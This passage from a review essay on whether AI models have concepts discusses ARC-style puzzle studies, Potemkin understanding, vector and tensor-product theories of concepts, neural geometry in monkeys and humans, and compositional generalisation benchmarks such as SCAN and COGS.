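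When the models saw pictures instead, their scores fell sharply. o3 produced the right grid for 6% of the puzzles without tools and 29% when it could run its own programs. But with tools it stated the intended rule for 40%, so it often seems to have understood the rule without producing the right grid. Gemini stated the intended rule for 24% and produced the right grid for only 6%. All three models had trouble even working out the size of a grid from a picture. So, contrary to Fisher's argument, the models had a sense of sight, but it was poorly connected to their ability to reason.

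In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model that finds a rule can apply it reliably. They generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download, so the results don't cover the strongest models. The best one tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

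That last figure is better than it seems. If the model had an independent 63% chance with every grid, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of puzzles. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain puzzles, as we would expect if it had worked out some rules fully and others only partly. Its scores also varied by concept, from 83% for "centre" to 36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count".

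Mondorf and colleagues then looked at the model's activation vectors after it had read a puzzle's examples. They took one puzzle, a second that shared some property with it, and a third that didn't, and checked whether the first puzzle's vector was closer to the second's than to the third's. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time. In a middle layer, it happened 73% of the time when the shared property was the operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 64% when it was the ConceptARC concept. The figure for operations barely fell when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model seems to group puzzles more by operation than by concepts such as "inside and outside", though Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that it uses this grouping to find its answers.

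Reliability alone doesn't show that a system has a concept either. Mondorf and colleagues trained a tiny network from scratch on 24 examples of each puzzle, while the other models were given three. The network got all ten grids right in 58% of the puzzles, more than any of the large models, but it had learned only to apply these rules to grids.

### Defining a concept and failing to apply it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, compared different uses of the same concept. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when it had to fill in a missing word in a poem with this scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme. When then asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said they didn't.

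The argument starts from how exams work. A teacher can't check a student's judgment of every possible haiku, so the teacher asks a few questions and infers the rest. This works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining, writing and judging haiku.

Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that gives each item $x$, such as a definition or a poem, a verdict of valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that, for every $f$ in $F_h$,

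$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^* .$$

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation. But this inference depends on $F_h$. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may answer the same questions correctly without understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the villages said to have been only façades.

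To measure it, they took 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. The researchers then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly, by asking it to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. They doubled the error rate for classification, so that guessing would score 1:

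| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

In another test, models produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, and were then asked in a separate conversation which it was. On average, the models disagreed with themselves about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, which reasons before it answers.

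The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so giving a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people. It also argues that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are, and that there is no human score for comparison. The objection to doubling is fair for classification, but the post also halves the other two rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled.

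The missing human score is the most serious of these problems. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make, and even the post's author doubts that people would fail as often as the models. But some questions were hard to grade. For the psychological concepts, experts had to decide whether online forum posts showed particular biases, and people who understand the concepts could disagree about that.

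Mancoridis and colleagues answer part of the objection about definitions by also requiring correct answers to several classification questions. Models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on further questions. So even if a definition is too weak a test, the gap doesn't come only from relying on definitions. Their formal definition is very demanding, though, because one wrong verdict makes $f$ different from $f^*$. A person who understood haiku but once miscounted a syllable would fail it too.

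### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) combined the two kinds of test in *PotARCin*. They gave five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the examples from an ARC puzzle and tested five uses of its rule. A model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair that does, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid.

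On 400 public puzzles, the models solved 63–89% in the standard way, but managed all five other uses for only 21–58%. The standard score was also a poor predictor of performance on the other five. Kimi K2.5 was 24 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the standard test, but the two did about equally well on the five uses. On 50 new puzzles, no model managed all five uses more than 8% of the time. The models were particularly bad at spotting misuse in the new puzzles, accepting 47–71% of the wrong answers people had given.

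Part of the gap would exist even if success at each use were independent, since a model with an 85% chance at each would manage all five only 44% of the time. The models did better than independence would predict, so success at one use tended to come with success at others. This could be because they had a shared grasp of the rule, or because some puzzles are easier across all the uses.

To see how much the variety of uses mattered, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already managed all five uses. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials that tested each use once more, compared with 20.2% of trials that tested a single use five times. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from ordinary unreliability, and a smaller share from the change of use.

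Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer elsewhere, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. Such a low figure is almost inevitable, since a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. It matters more that models made such mistakes at all. Each test took place in a new conversation, so a model may have worked out the right rule in one and a wrong rule in another, without contradicting a rule stated in the same conversation. The models also generally ran with little time to reason, and there are no human scores for the five uses.

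### No concept, part of one, or a different one

*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, describes models' successes and failures as unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. Several explanations are possible, and they predict different errors.

A model may have separate skills instead of a concept. It might have learned from dictionaries to define "haiku" and from poems to write haikus, without connecting the two. Its errors in one task would then not help us predict its errors in another. GPT-4o often contradicts itself, which fits this explanation.

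Alternatively, the model may have part of the concept. People often do, and we don't usually say that someone who is wrong about where in the body arthritis occurs has no concept of it. If so, the model's errors should fall in particular areas, with reliable performance on ordinary cases and weak performance on unusual ones. Qwen3.5-27B's successes are concentrated in certain puzzles, which is consistent with this.

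If the model has a different concept, its errors should be consistent, because it is applying another rule correctly. Gemini's rule about the two smallest objects is a clear example. DeepSeek-R1 may be another, since it rarely disagreed with its own verdicts even though it got 39% of its examples wrong by the researchers' standards, but it could also have made the same mistake twice.

A model may also have a concept but fail to use it in some tasks. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on a test about what other people know and believe, a Llama model identified people's states of mind 99.4% of the time but was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to predict or judge their behaviour. The gap was much smaller on another test, and the researchers closed part of it without giving the model a new ability. If a better prompt removes a failure,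 that failure is poor evidence that the model lacked the concept.

Most experiments can't separate these explanations, because they count errors without checking whether the errors in different tasks are consistent with each other. A more informative experiment would change how a model uses a concept in one task and check whether its use in other tasks changes too. For example, a tester could show a model several poems with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables and call them all "haiku", without stating the rule. If the model reuses a single representation, its definition of a haiku, the haiku it writes and its judgements of other poems should all change to match. If only the haiku it writes change, the skills are probably separate. Mondorf and colleagues suggest a similar experiment on a model's internal activations. It would shift the activation vector for one puzzle towards those of puzzles with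 a different operation, to see whether the model then carries out that operation instead.

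## The view that vectors can themselves be compositional concepts

Vector theories of concepts hold that a concept is a vector, in a person as well as in a network, and that it gets its meaning from its relations to other vectors and from what the system does with them. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues give a broad defence of this idea in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*. On their account, ACCORDION, SEVEN and even "things you'd take from your home in a fire" are points in a space with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions. No single number in such a vector has to mean anything by itself.

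### Similarity and structure

Concepts seem to be graded. People accept "a robin is a bird" faster than "a goose is a bird", and they treat some even numbers as more typical than others, although evenness has a strict definition. Distance between vectors can explain this, since ROBIN can lie closer to BIRD than GOOSE does. The psychologist Roger Shepard developed methods for placing items in a space so that the distances match people's judgements of similarity. When applied to judgements about pairs of colours, these methods recover the colour wheel.

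*What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) lists similarity as one of four mathematical approaches to concepts, alongside abstraction, function and invariance. Similarity alone is not enough, because a goldfish is a poor match for both "pet" and "fish" but a good match for "pet fish". Concepts also have structure. In "The lightning caused the fire", the lightning and the fire have different roles, and nothing about lightning in general makes it a cause.

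Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors can supply this structure too. Their explanation starts from a computer that has only whole numbers. It can still handle fractions if it stores each one as a pair and adds the pairs by the rule

$$(a,b) + (c,d) = (ad + cb,\; bd).$$

Under the rule for adding fractions, the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 3) add up to (5, 6), just as a half plus a third is five sixths. The first number in each pair is the numerator only because the rule treats it as one. In the same way, a vector could mean AND or STAMP because of how a system operates on it. Piantadosi and Hill applied this idea, called conceptual role, to language models.

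Vectors can hold logic, lists and programs, but this doesn't show that a particular brain or network uses them that way, because very simple systems can imitate any computation. Piantadosi and colleagues list as an open question what evidence could distinguish vector theories from their rivals. Every neural network has activation vectors, so finding them can't settle whether it has concepts. The evidence has to come from how the vectors are arranged and what the system does with them.

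The position of one vector also captures only part of a concept. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, 125 people wrote short definitions, which a language model turned into vectors. The vectors grouped correctly by concept, even when the researchers removed the word being defined. But when the researchers used a person's definition to predict what that person would count as an instance, they were right only 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and because people were not fully consistent, the best possible score was about 89%.

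### Who loves whom

Suppose a system represents John as (1, 0) and Mary as (0, 1), and represents a sentence by adding the vectors for the people in it. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both become (1, 1), so the sum doesn't show who loves whom. Similarly, a sum of features for "boat" and "bridge" doesn't show which is on top. Representing which part goes with which is called binding.

Smolensky's solution uses vectors for roles as well as for names. Let the agent, who does the loving, be (1, 0), and let the patient, who is loved, be (0, 1). The tensor product of a name and a role multiplies each number in the name by each number in the role and sets out the results in a grid, with a row for each number in the name and a column for each number in the role. A sentence is the sum of its grids:

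$$\text{John loves Mary:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{Mary loves John:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two sentences now have different representations. Multiplying a grid by the agent's vector gives its left column. In the first sentence that column is (1, 0), or John, and in the second it is (0, 1), or Mary. Multiplying by the patient's vector gives the right column. A third role could hold the verb.

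With such simple vectors, the grid looks like a set of separate cells for "John as agent", "John as patient" and so on. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to this kind of arrangement because nothing connected "boat above" with "boat below". But if John is (0.6, 0.8), those two numbers appear in the left column when he is the agent and in the right column when he is the patient, so the same vector represents him in both roles. Anyone new, such as Carol, can fill either role as soon as she has a vector, because the rule multiplies any name by any role. A system that worked like this would therefore be systematic by default, as a symbol system is.

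The grids grow quickly, however. Names with 1,000 numbers and ten roles need a grid of 10,000. To represent "Bill knows that John loves Mary", the system has to bind that whole grid to another role, which takes 100,000. Vector symbolic architectures, a family of related methods, avoid this by multiplying two vectors number by number, so that the result is no longer than either of them. Piantadosi and colleagues give the example of storing the birthplaces of two American presidents in one vector:

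$$y = \text{Virginia} \odot \text{Washington} + \text{Texas} \odot \text{Johnson}.$$

Dividing $y$ by the vector for Johnson gives Texas plus some noise. If the vectors are random lists of 10,000 ones and minus ones, the result's cosine with Texas will be about 0.71, and its cosine with any unrelated vector will usually be within about 0.02 of zero. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Each further fact adds more noise, much as extra features interfere with one another in superposition.

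The method works because random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, but this means it can't explain graded similarity. If ROBIN and BIRD are random, ROBIN is no closer to BIRD than to TEXAS. Tensor products can keep similar names similar if the roles are at right angles, but they give odd results for whole sentences. The two grids above are at right angles to each other, so, leaving the verb aside, "John loves Mary" is no more like "Mary loves John" than like a sentence about two other people. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that each task might use its own projection of a shared vector. For now, the arguments that vectors can provide similarity and that they can provide structure rest largely on different models. Finding out whether trained language models bind words to roles in any such way requires experiments on their internal workings.

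### Testing a direction under new conditions

In Smolensky's scheme, the theorist chooses the vectors. Neuroscientists have to work out from recordings whether a brain uses the same code for a property in different circumstances. One test is cross-condition generalisation, the accuracy of a probe trained under some conditions and tested under others it never saw. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, explain it with red and blue circles and triangles. The numbers here are invented, with three neurons and two possible arrangements:

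| Item | Square arrangement | Tetrahedral arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Red triangle | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Blue circle | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Blue triangle | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) |

In both arrangements, the second number is positive for circles and negative for triangles, so a probe trained on all four items can classify shape perfectly. Ordinary probe accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish the arrangements.

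In the square arrangement, a shape probe trained only on the red items learns that circles have a positive second number, and this rule also classifies the blue items correctly. In the tetrahedral arrangement, the red circle differs from the red triangle in both its second and third numbers, so the probe adds these two numbers and labels an item a circle if the total is positive. The total is 1 − 1 = 0 for the blue circle and −1 + 1 = 0 for the blue triangle, so both lie exactly on the boundary and the probe can't tell them apart.

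Bernardi and colleagues (2020) also used a more direct measure, the parallelism score, which is the cosine of the angle between the step from circle to triangle among red items and the same step among blue ones. In the square arrangement both steps are (0, −2, 0), so the score is 1. In the tetrahedral arrangement they are (0, −2, −2) and (0, −2, 2), which are at right angles, so the score is 0. If the third numbers were half as large, the score would be 0.6, and a probe trained on red items would get the blue ones right by a smaller margin. Unlike cross-condition accuracy, which also depends on how much the responses vary from trial to trial, the parallelism score depends only on the average position of each item.

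In the tetrahedral arrangement, a probe can divide the four items into pairs in any way. It could, for example, use the third number to separate the red circle and blue triangle from the other two, which is impossible in the square arrangement. This flexibility would help an animal that doesn't yet know which distinction matters. The square arrangement lacks it, but has a direction that represents shape whatever the colour.

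Fascianelli and colleagues found that two monkeys with the same accuracy on a task encoded it quite differently. Cues on a screen signalled whether the monkeys should repeat their last choice or switch. While the cue was visible, one monkey's code for the cue's shape generalised across conditions, but its code for the rule did not. An ordinary probe could still read the rule. In the other monkey, the code for the rule generalised and the code for the shape did not. The researchers then re-examined the monkeys' reaction times and found a matching difference that they had missed.

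### Monkeys learning a second pair of colours

Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, tracked how such a code developed. Two macaques saw a colour and then a shape. A square brought a reward after blue, and a diamond brought one after green. Once the monkeys had learned this, the researchers introduced pink and khaki, which had the same roles as blue and green. A monkey could learn the new combinations as separate facts or recognise that one of the new colours meant the same as blue.

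Early on, neurons that distinguished blue from green did not distinguish the new colours in a similar way. The correlation between the two preferences was −0.15, not reliably different from zero, but it rose to 0.37 by the last stage of learning. An ordinary probe could decode what the colour meant about equally well throughout. A probe trained on one pair of colours and tested on the other improved with learning, and eventually did about as well as the ordinary probe. The monkeys' brains therefore contained the information from the start, but only gradually came to represent it in a form that applied to both pairs.

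The recordings came from only two animals, and the electrodes moved between sessions, so the early and late results are from different neurons. The researchers did not intervene on the code. The monkeys had a head start with the new colours in the first few sessions, when the shared code for colour was still weak, so this code probably doesn't explain everything they carried over from the first pair.

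Brains may also keep codes separate but easy to convert into one another. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 neurons while 21 people chased prey in a video game. Ten patterns of activity accounted for 70.7% of the variation in the neurons' maps of the player's position, but only 12.4% of the variation in their maps of the prey's position. Even so, a linear formula partly predicted one map from the other, accounting for 29% of the variation in cases it had not been fitted to. In Smolensky's grids, likewise, John as agent and John as patient occupy different columns, so they don't get confused, and a fixed linear step turns one into the other.

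### What free combination requires of the vectors

These experiments show that some brains have arrangements that help a code to generalise. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask whether a network that handles new combinations *must* have one. They describe each picture by $k$ properties, such as shape, colour and size, and imagine training linear probes for these properties on some of the combinations. They then set three requirements:

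- **Divisibility:** the probes must leave room for every combination, so that some possible vector would count as, say, large, red and square.
- **Transferability:** probes trained on any permitted set of combinations must be right about all the others.
- **Stability:** probes trained on different permitted sets must give every picture the same probabilities.

For properties with two values each, they prove that the vector $z_c$ for a combination $c$ must then be a sum with one part for each property, and that the steps between values of different properties must be at right angles:

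$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\cdot(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j .$$

An example with two properties shows why the right angles matter. Suppose the red circle is at (0, 0), changing a circle to a triangle adds (2, 0), and changing red to blue adds (1, 2). The vectors are sums, but the two changes are not at right angles. Standard training, which adjusts the probe in small steps to reduce its error, eventually settles on the boundary with the widest margin between circles and triangles. If the blue triangle is missing from training, that boundary is a slanted line, and the probe classifies the blue triangle correctly. If the blue circle is missing instead, the boundary is the vertical line halfway between the red circle and the red triangle, and the blue circle at (1, 2) falls exactly on it. If changing red to blue added (0, 2) instead, the boundary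 would be the same whichever item was missing, and the probe would always classify that item correctly.

The proof also has to show that the vectors are sums. When only one training item is a triangle, the widest-margin boundary must place that item exactly at the edge of the margin. Each item is the only one with its shape in some permitted training set, and stability makes the boundary the same for all the sets. So every triangle gets the same shape score, and every circle gets the opposite score. It follows, after some algebra, that the shortest line between the two classes joins items that differ only in shape. Changing the shape therefore always moves the vector by the same step. Changing the colour doesn't change the shape score, so the step for colour must be at right angles to the step for shape.

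Uselis and colleagues also prove that $k$ properties need at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each has. Three yes-or-no properties have eight combinations, but three straight lines can divide a flat sheet into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few. This is compatible with superposition, in which a layer can represent far more features than it has dimensions. Superposition works only when few features are present at once, so the features can't all combine freely.

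### What the proof assumes

The result applies to linear probes that standard training has brought to the widest margin, and to properties with two values. Uselis and colleagues extend the same form to properties with more values when they test real models, but the proof doesn't cover these. The training set must also contain either just over half of all combinations, or one item plus one variant of it for each property. With ten yes-or-no properties, that means 513 or 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

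Stability is the most demanding assumption. It requires identical probabilities after retraining, not just the same answers, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. They show that without it, a linear probe can classify every combination correctly even though the vectors are not sums of parts. The proof also treats the network as fixed and retrains only the probes, whereas developers train the network itself, usually once and on one set of data. A model that classified every new combination correctly but gave slightly different probabilities after retraining would not have to satisfy the theorem's conclusion exactly.

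Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that describing a picture as a list of properties also leaves out binding. They introduce the problem with pictures of a cat on a person and a person on a cat, but they ask only whether the model recognises a person in both. A model could do that without representing who is on top.

If we treat "who is the agent" and "who is the patient" as two properties, Smolensky's grid for "John loves Mary" is a sum of two parts, and the steps for the two properties are at right angles, as the theorem requires. But the vectors for John as agent and John as patient would also meet this requirement if they had nothing in common. The theorem ensures that every combination is available, but it doesn't require the combinations involving John to share one representation of him. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about that shared representation.

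### What image models have

Uselis and colleagues tested these predictions on three families of image models. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with text, and DINO learns from pictures alone. The test pictures varied in known ways, such as the shape, colour and position of an object. The researchers found the part of a vector that goes with a value such as "red" by averaging the vectors of all the red pictures. They then measured how much of the variation among the vectors could be accounted for by sums of these parts. A score of 1 would mean that every vector was exactly such a sum.

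This score can mislead if a few directions dominate. In one invented example, the vectors carried no information about one of two properties and still scored 0.99. The researchers rescaled the vectors first, which lowered that example's score to 0.56. On the rescaled measure, the real models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, and beat the baseline on every set of pictures. So the models have a good deal of the predicted structure but are far from the ideal.

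The steps for different properties were also nearly perpendicular to each other. Their average absolute cosine was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. For steps between values of the same property, the average was about 0.54.

Models whose vectors were closer to sums also did better on new combinations. In the main test, the researchers trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. The pattern also held for larger and smaller training sets, though it flattened out where most models were nearly perfect. This fits the theory, but a correlation across models doesn't show that the arrangement causes the success, since better training could improve both. Changing the arrangement inside one model and measuring its accuracy again would be a stronger test.

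### Vectors for mathematical concepts

The properties in those pictures are independent, so any shape can have any colour. Many concepts are more closely related. For example, every square is a rectangle, but not every rectangle is a square. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested whether vectors represent such relations in mathematics, where definitions determine exactly which concepts include which.

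He had a language model write up to 90 short texts about each of 201 mathematical concepts, and ran the texts through other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The vector for a concept was the average activation at the end of its texts, minus the average over all the concepts. Researchers often build vectors for emotions and character traits this way.

The vectors reflected how closely two concepts are related. Gangloff drew a graph that linked each kind of mathematical structure to the broader kinds that include it. He measured how strongly texts about one structure matched the vector for another, on a scale where the second structure's own texts score 1. In one model, the match with a broader structure was 0.42 when the two were three links apart and 0.26 when they were five links apart.

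But the vectors did not show which of two concepts included the other. If they had, a text about squares would have matched RECTANGLE better than a text about rectangles matched SQUARE. The match was stronger in the expected direction for only 54–59% of 520 pairs, which is not reliably better than chance. Texts about a structure also matched the broader structures that include it no better than they matched unrelated ones at the same distance.

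The vectors also did not combine the way definitions do. A monoid is a semigroup with an identity element, so we might expect its vector to be roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for "semigroup" and "identity element". Across 14 structures, the best weighted sum accounted for about 20% of the vector, compared with 12–17% for randomly chosen concepts. Gangloff then compared pairs of structures that differ by one requirement, such as having inverses. If the vectors are compositional, adding the same requirement should always move the vector in the same direction, which is what the parallelism score measures for shapes and colours. The average cosine between these directions was only 0.03–0.06. Both tests were small, but they give little support to the idea that these vectors are compositional.

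Even the information about distance may come from vocabulary. Gangloff built similar vectors from only the words in the texts, and they reflected distance at least as well. After he removed what the word-based vectors could explain, the models' vectors no longer reflected distance. Adding a concept's vector to a model's activations had little effect on its writing, except over a narrow range of strengths and in texts where the concept was already relevant.

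However, the models represented some of what the vectors missed. Gangloff trained a probe to tell true statements of the form "x is a c" from false ones, and tested it on kinds of structure missing from its training. The hardest cases were near misses, such as calling a non-abelian group abelian. Given a true statement and a near miss, the probe ranked the true one higher about 85% of the time in the smaller model and 98% in the larger one. A probe given only word counts failed.

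So the models had the information, and the failure came from how Gangloff had built the vectors. He also built vectors from questions such as "Is x a c?", reading the activations at the object's name and subtracting the average for objects that are not instances of c. In the larger model, these vectors ranked instances above other objects 82–89% of the time. But they still failed most of the closest comparisons when he applied them to ordinary texts about the objects.

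Vector theorists can accept all this, because Piantadosi and colleagues hold that a concept's meaning depends on how a system uses its vectors as well as on their positions. A model might infer that every monoid is a semigroup when it processes the claim, instead of storing the fact in the positions of MONOID and SEMIGROUP. Then even an accurate map of the concepts' positions would leave out part of their meaning.

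## Does success on new combinations show compositional concepts?

Anyone who knows what "twice" means and has learned a new verb, "dax", can work out how to dax twice. To find out whether a network can do something similar, researchers train it on some combinations of words and test it on others it has never seen. Much of the evidence about compositional concepts in networks comes from such tests of compositional generalisation.

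In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) describe an early version of the idea, from Gareth Evans. He imagined a language of 100 sentences, made from ten names and ten predicates. A speaker could understand these sentences by combining their parts or by storing each one separately. To find out which, Evans suggested introducing a new name in a single sentence. A speaker who combines the parts should then understand the name with the other nine predicates, while one who stores whole sentences would have no basis for understanding the new combinations.

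### The "jump" test

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, gave neural networks a test of this kind. They built SCAN, a small language with 13 words and 20,910 commands, each of which translates into exactly one sequence of actions. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the correct output is to turn left twice, jump, and walk three times. The networks were recurrent, so they read each command one word at a time.

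When the networks learned from a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. But the remaining commands weren't very new. One was "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", and each half of it had appeared 83 times in training as part of other commands, so a network could succeed by joining two halves it had already learned.

In the harder test, the training commands included every command for the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left", but "jump" only on its own. The networks then had to carry out longer commands with "jump", and got only about 1.2% right, according to Russin and colleagues. They had learned what to do with "walk twice", but not a meaning for "twice" that they could apply to a verb they had only seen alone.

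A convolutional network, which processes several neighbouring words at once, did much better in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (Dessì, 2019). However, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), its errors were unsystematic. A network that had learned a rule for "twice" should apply it correctly from one command to the next, so scattered errors suggest that it had not fully learned the rule. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) adds that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

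### New words and new structures

The "jump" test puts a word into structures that the network was trained on with other words. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) calls this lexical generalisation and contrasts it with structural generalisation, where the structure itself is new. Both occur in COGS, a set of tests from 2020 in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) counts 18 of the 21 kinds of test in COGS as lexical and three as structural.

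| What is new | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|
| A word in a known structure | "Paula", on its own | "Paula painted a cake" |
| The position of a phrase | "Emma ate the cake on the table" | "The cake on the table burned" |
| The depth of nesting | "Noah knew that Emma said that the cat painted" | "Noah knew that Emma said that John saw that the cat painted" |

*ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists nine earlier models that scored 53–99% on the lexical tests but zero when a phrase like "the cake on the table" moved from the object of the sentence to the subject. Wu and colleagues argue that much of this failure came from the way COGS writes its formulas, which would make the zeros weaker evidence that the models had no general way of combining phrases.

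COGS numbers each thing in a sentence by the position of its word, counting from zero. In "Emma ate the cake on the table", the cake is number 3. In "The cake on the table burned", it is number 1. During training, any noun with a phrase like "on the table" attached has a fairly high number, because it always comes after the verb. The correct answers in the test need low numbers, which the network has never seen with such phrases. Changing the numbers consistently would not change the formula's meaning, but COGS marks any other numbering as wrong.

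Even trivial details of the formulas affected the results. Removing a redundant prefix from each number raised the accuracy of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, from 62% to 81% on one of the lexical tests.

Deeper nesting also makes sentences longer, so the test formulas contained numbers that never occurred in training. Wu and colleagues made long training sentences by joining existing ones, without nesting anything more deeply. After they added enough of these, their models did far better at new depths than any published model. Most of the original failure therefore came from length and numbering rather than nesting.

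The evidence is weaker for phrases that move to the subject. Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front of training sentences and inserted the filler word "um" in places, which changed the numbers but not the meanings. This raised the transformer's score only from 0% to about 20%. The score rose to 83% when they added sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", whose formulas labelled "painting the spaceship" in the same way as "on the table". But these sentences show the network that a subject can have a phrase attached to it, which is much of what the test was meant to find out. When the new phrases had their own label, the score was 25%. Wu and colleagues blame mostly the numbering, but these results suggest that the new structure was also difficult.

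That difficulty has lasted. A system described in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) scored 100% on all 18 lexical kinds of test but 0% on the kind that moves a phrase from the object to the subject. But this failure isn't obviously a mistake. Wu and colleagues point out that languages often treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner that has only seen such phrases attached to objects could reasonably conclude that they belong nowhere else. The same worry applies to SLOG, a later set of tests with 17 more structural kinds, because some of its test sentences contain relative clauses and none of its training sentences do.

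### A network that practised on invented languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported that a standard transformer could pass tests like the "jump" test after they trained it on a long series of small invented languages instead of one. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

In the language they used to test people, four words stand for coloured circles. "Dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. Three other words act on the colours around them. "Fep" makes the colour before it appear three times, "blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. So "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green, and "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green. The fourth colour word appears only on its own in the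 examples, like "jump" in SCAN, and learners then have to use it in combinations.

The network trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated rules. In each episode it received up to 14 examples of phrases with their circles, together with a new phrase to translate. Its weights were fixed after training, so it had to infer the meanings in a new language from the examples in that episode.

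Twenty-five people studied the same kind of examples, which stayed on the screen, and gave exactly the right circles 80.7% of the time. The network averaged 82.4% when Lake and Baroni sampled its answers according to the probabilities it gave them. When they took its most probable answers, the best of ten training runs was right every time. People and the network also made some of the same types of error, such as giving one circle for each word, as if every word were a colour.

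The closeness of those percentages is less impressive because Lake and Baroni deliberately trained the network on wrong answers of the kinds that people give, at about the same rates. More importantly, the network learned new languages from a few examples. Practice of this sort also solved the "jump" test. The same type of network got 99.27% of those commands wrong with ordinary training, but only 0.22% wrong with meta-learning, in which word meanings kept changing. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success with new combinations of colours and animals.

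However, the method failed completely on the structural tests in COGS and on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs than those in training. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its phrases are new. They also claimed to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which critics soon examined.

### What happened with other phrases

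Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network trained only on correct answers, which Lake and Baroni had found to be the most systematic. They kept the examples from the original test, replaced the phrase to translate with 100 randomly generated ones, and tried every assignment of words to colours. The network translated 51 of the phrases correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

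One phrase the network sometimes got wrong has the form "red surround blue after blue thrice". Here "surround", "after" and "thrice" stand for the three invented words, and blue is the colour that appeared only on its own in the examples. The correct answer is three blues followed by red, blue, red. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that the network could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which differs by one word. But that phrase is much easier, because the answer is six blues whatever order the network applies the rules in, so getting it right is not good evidence that the network combined the rules correctly.

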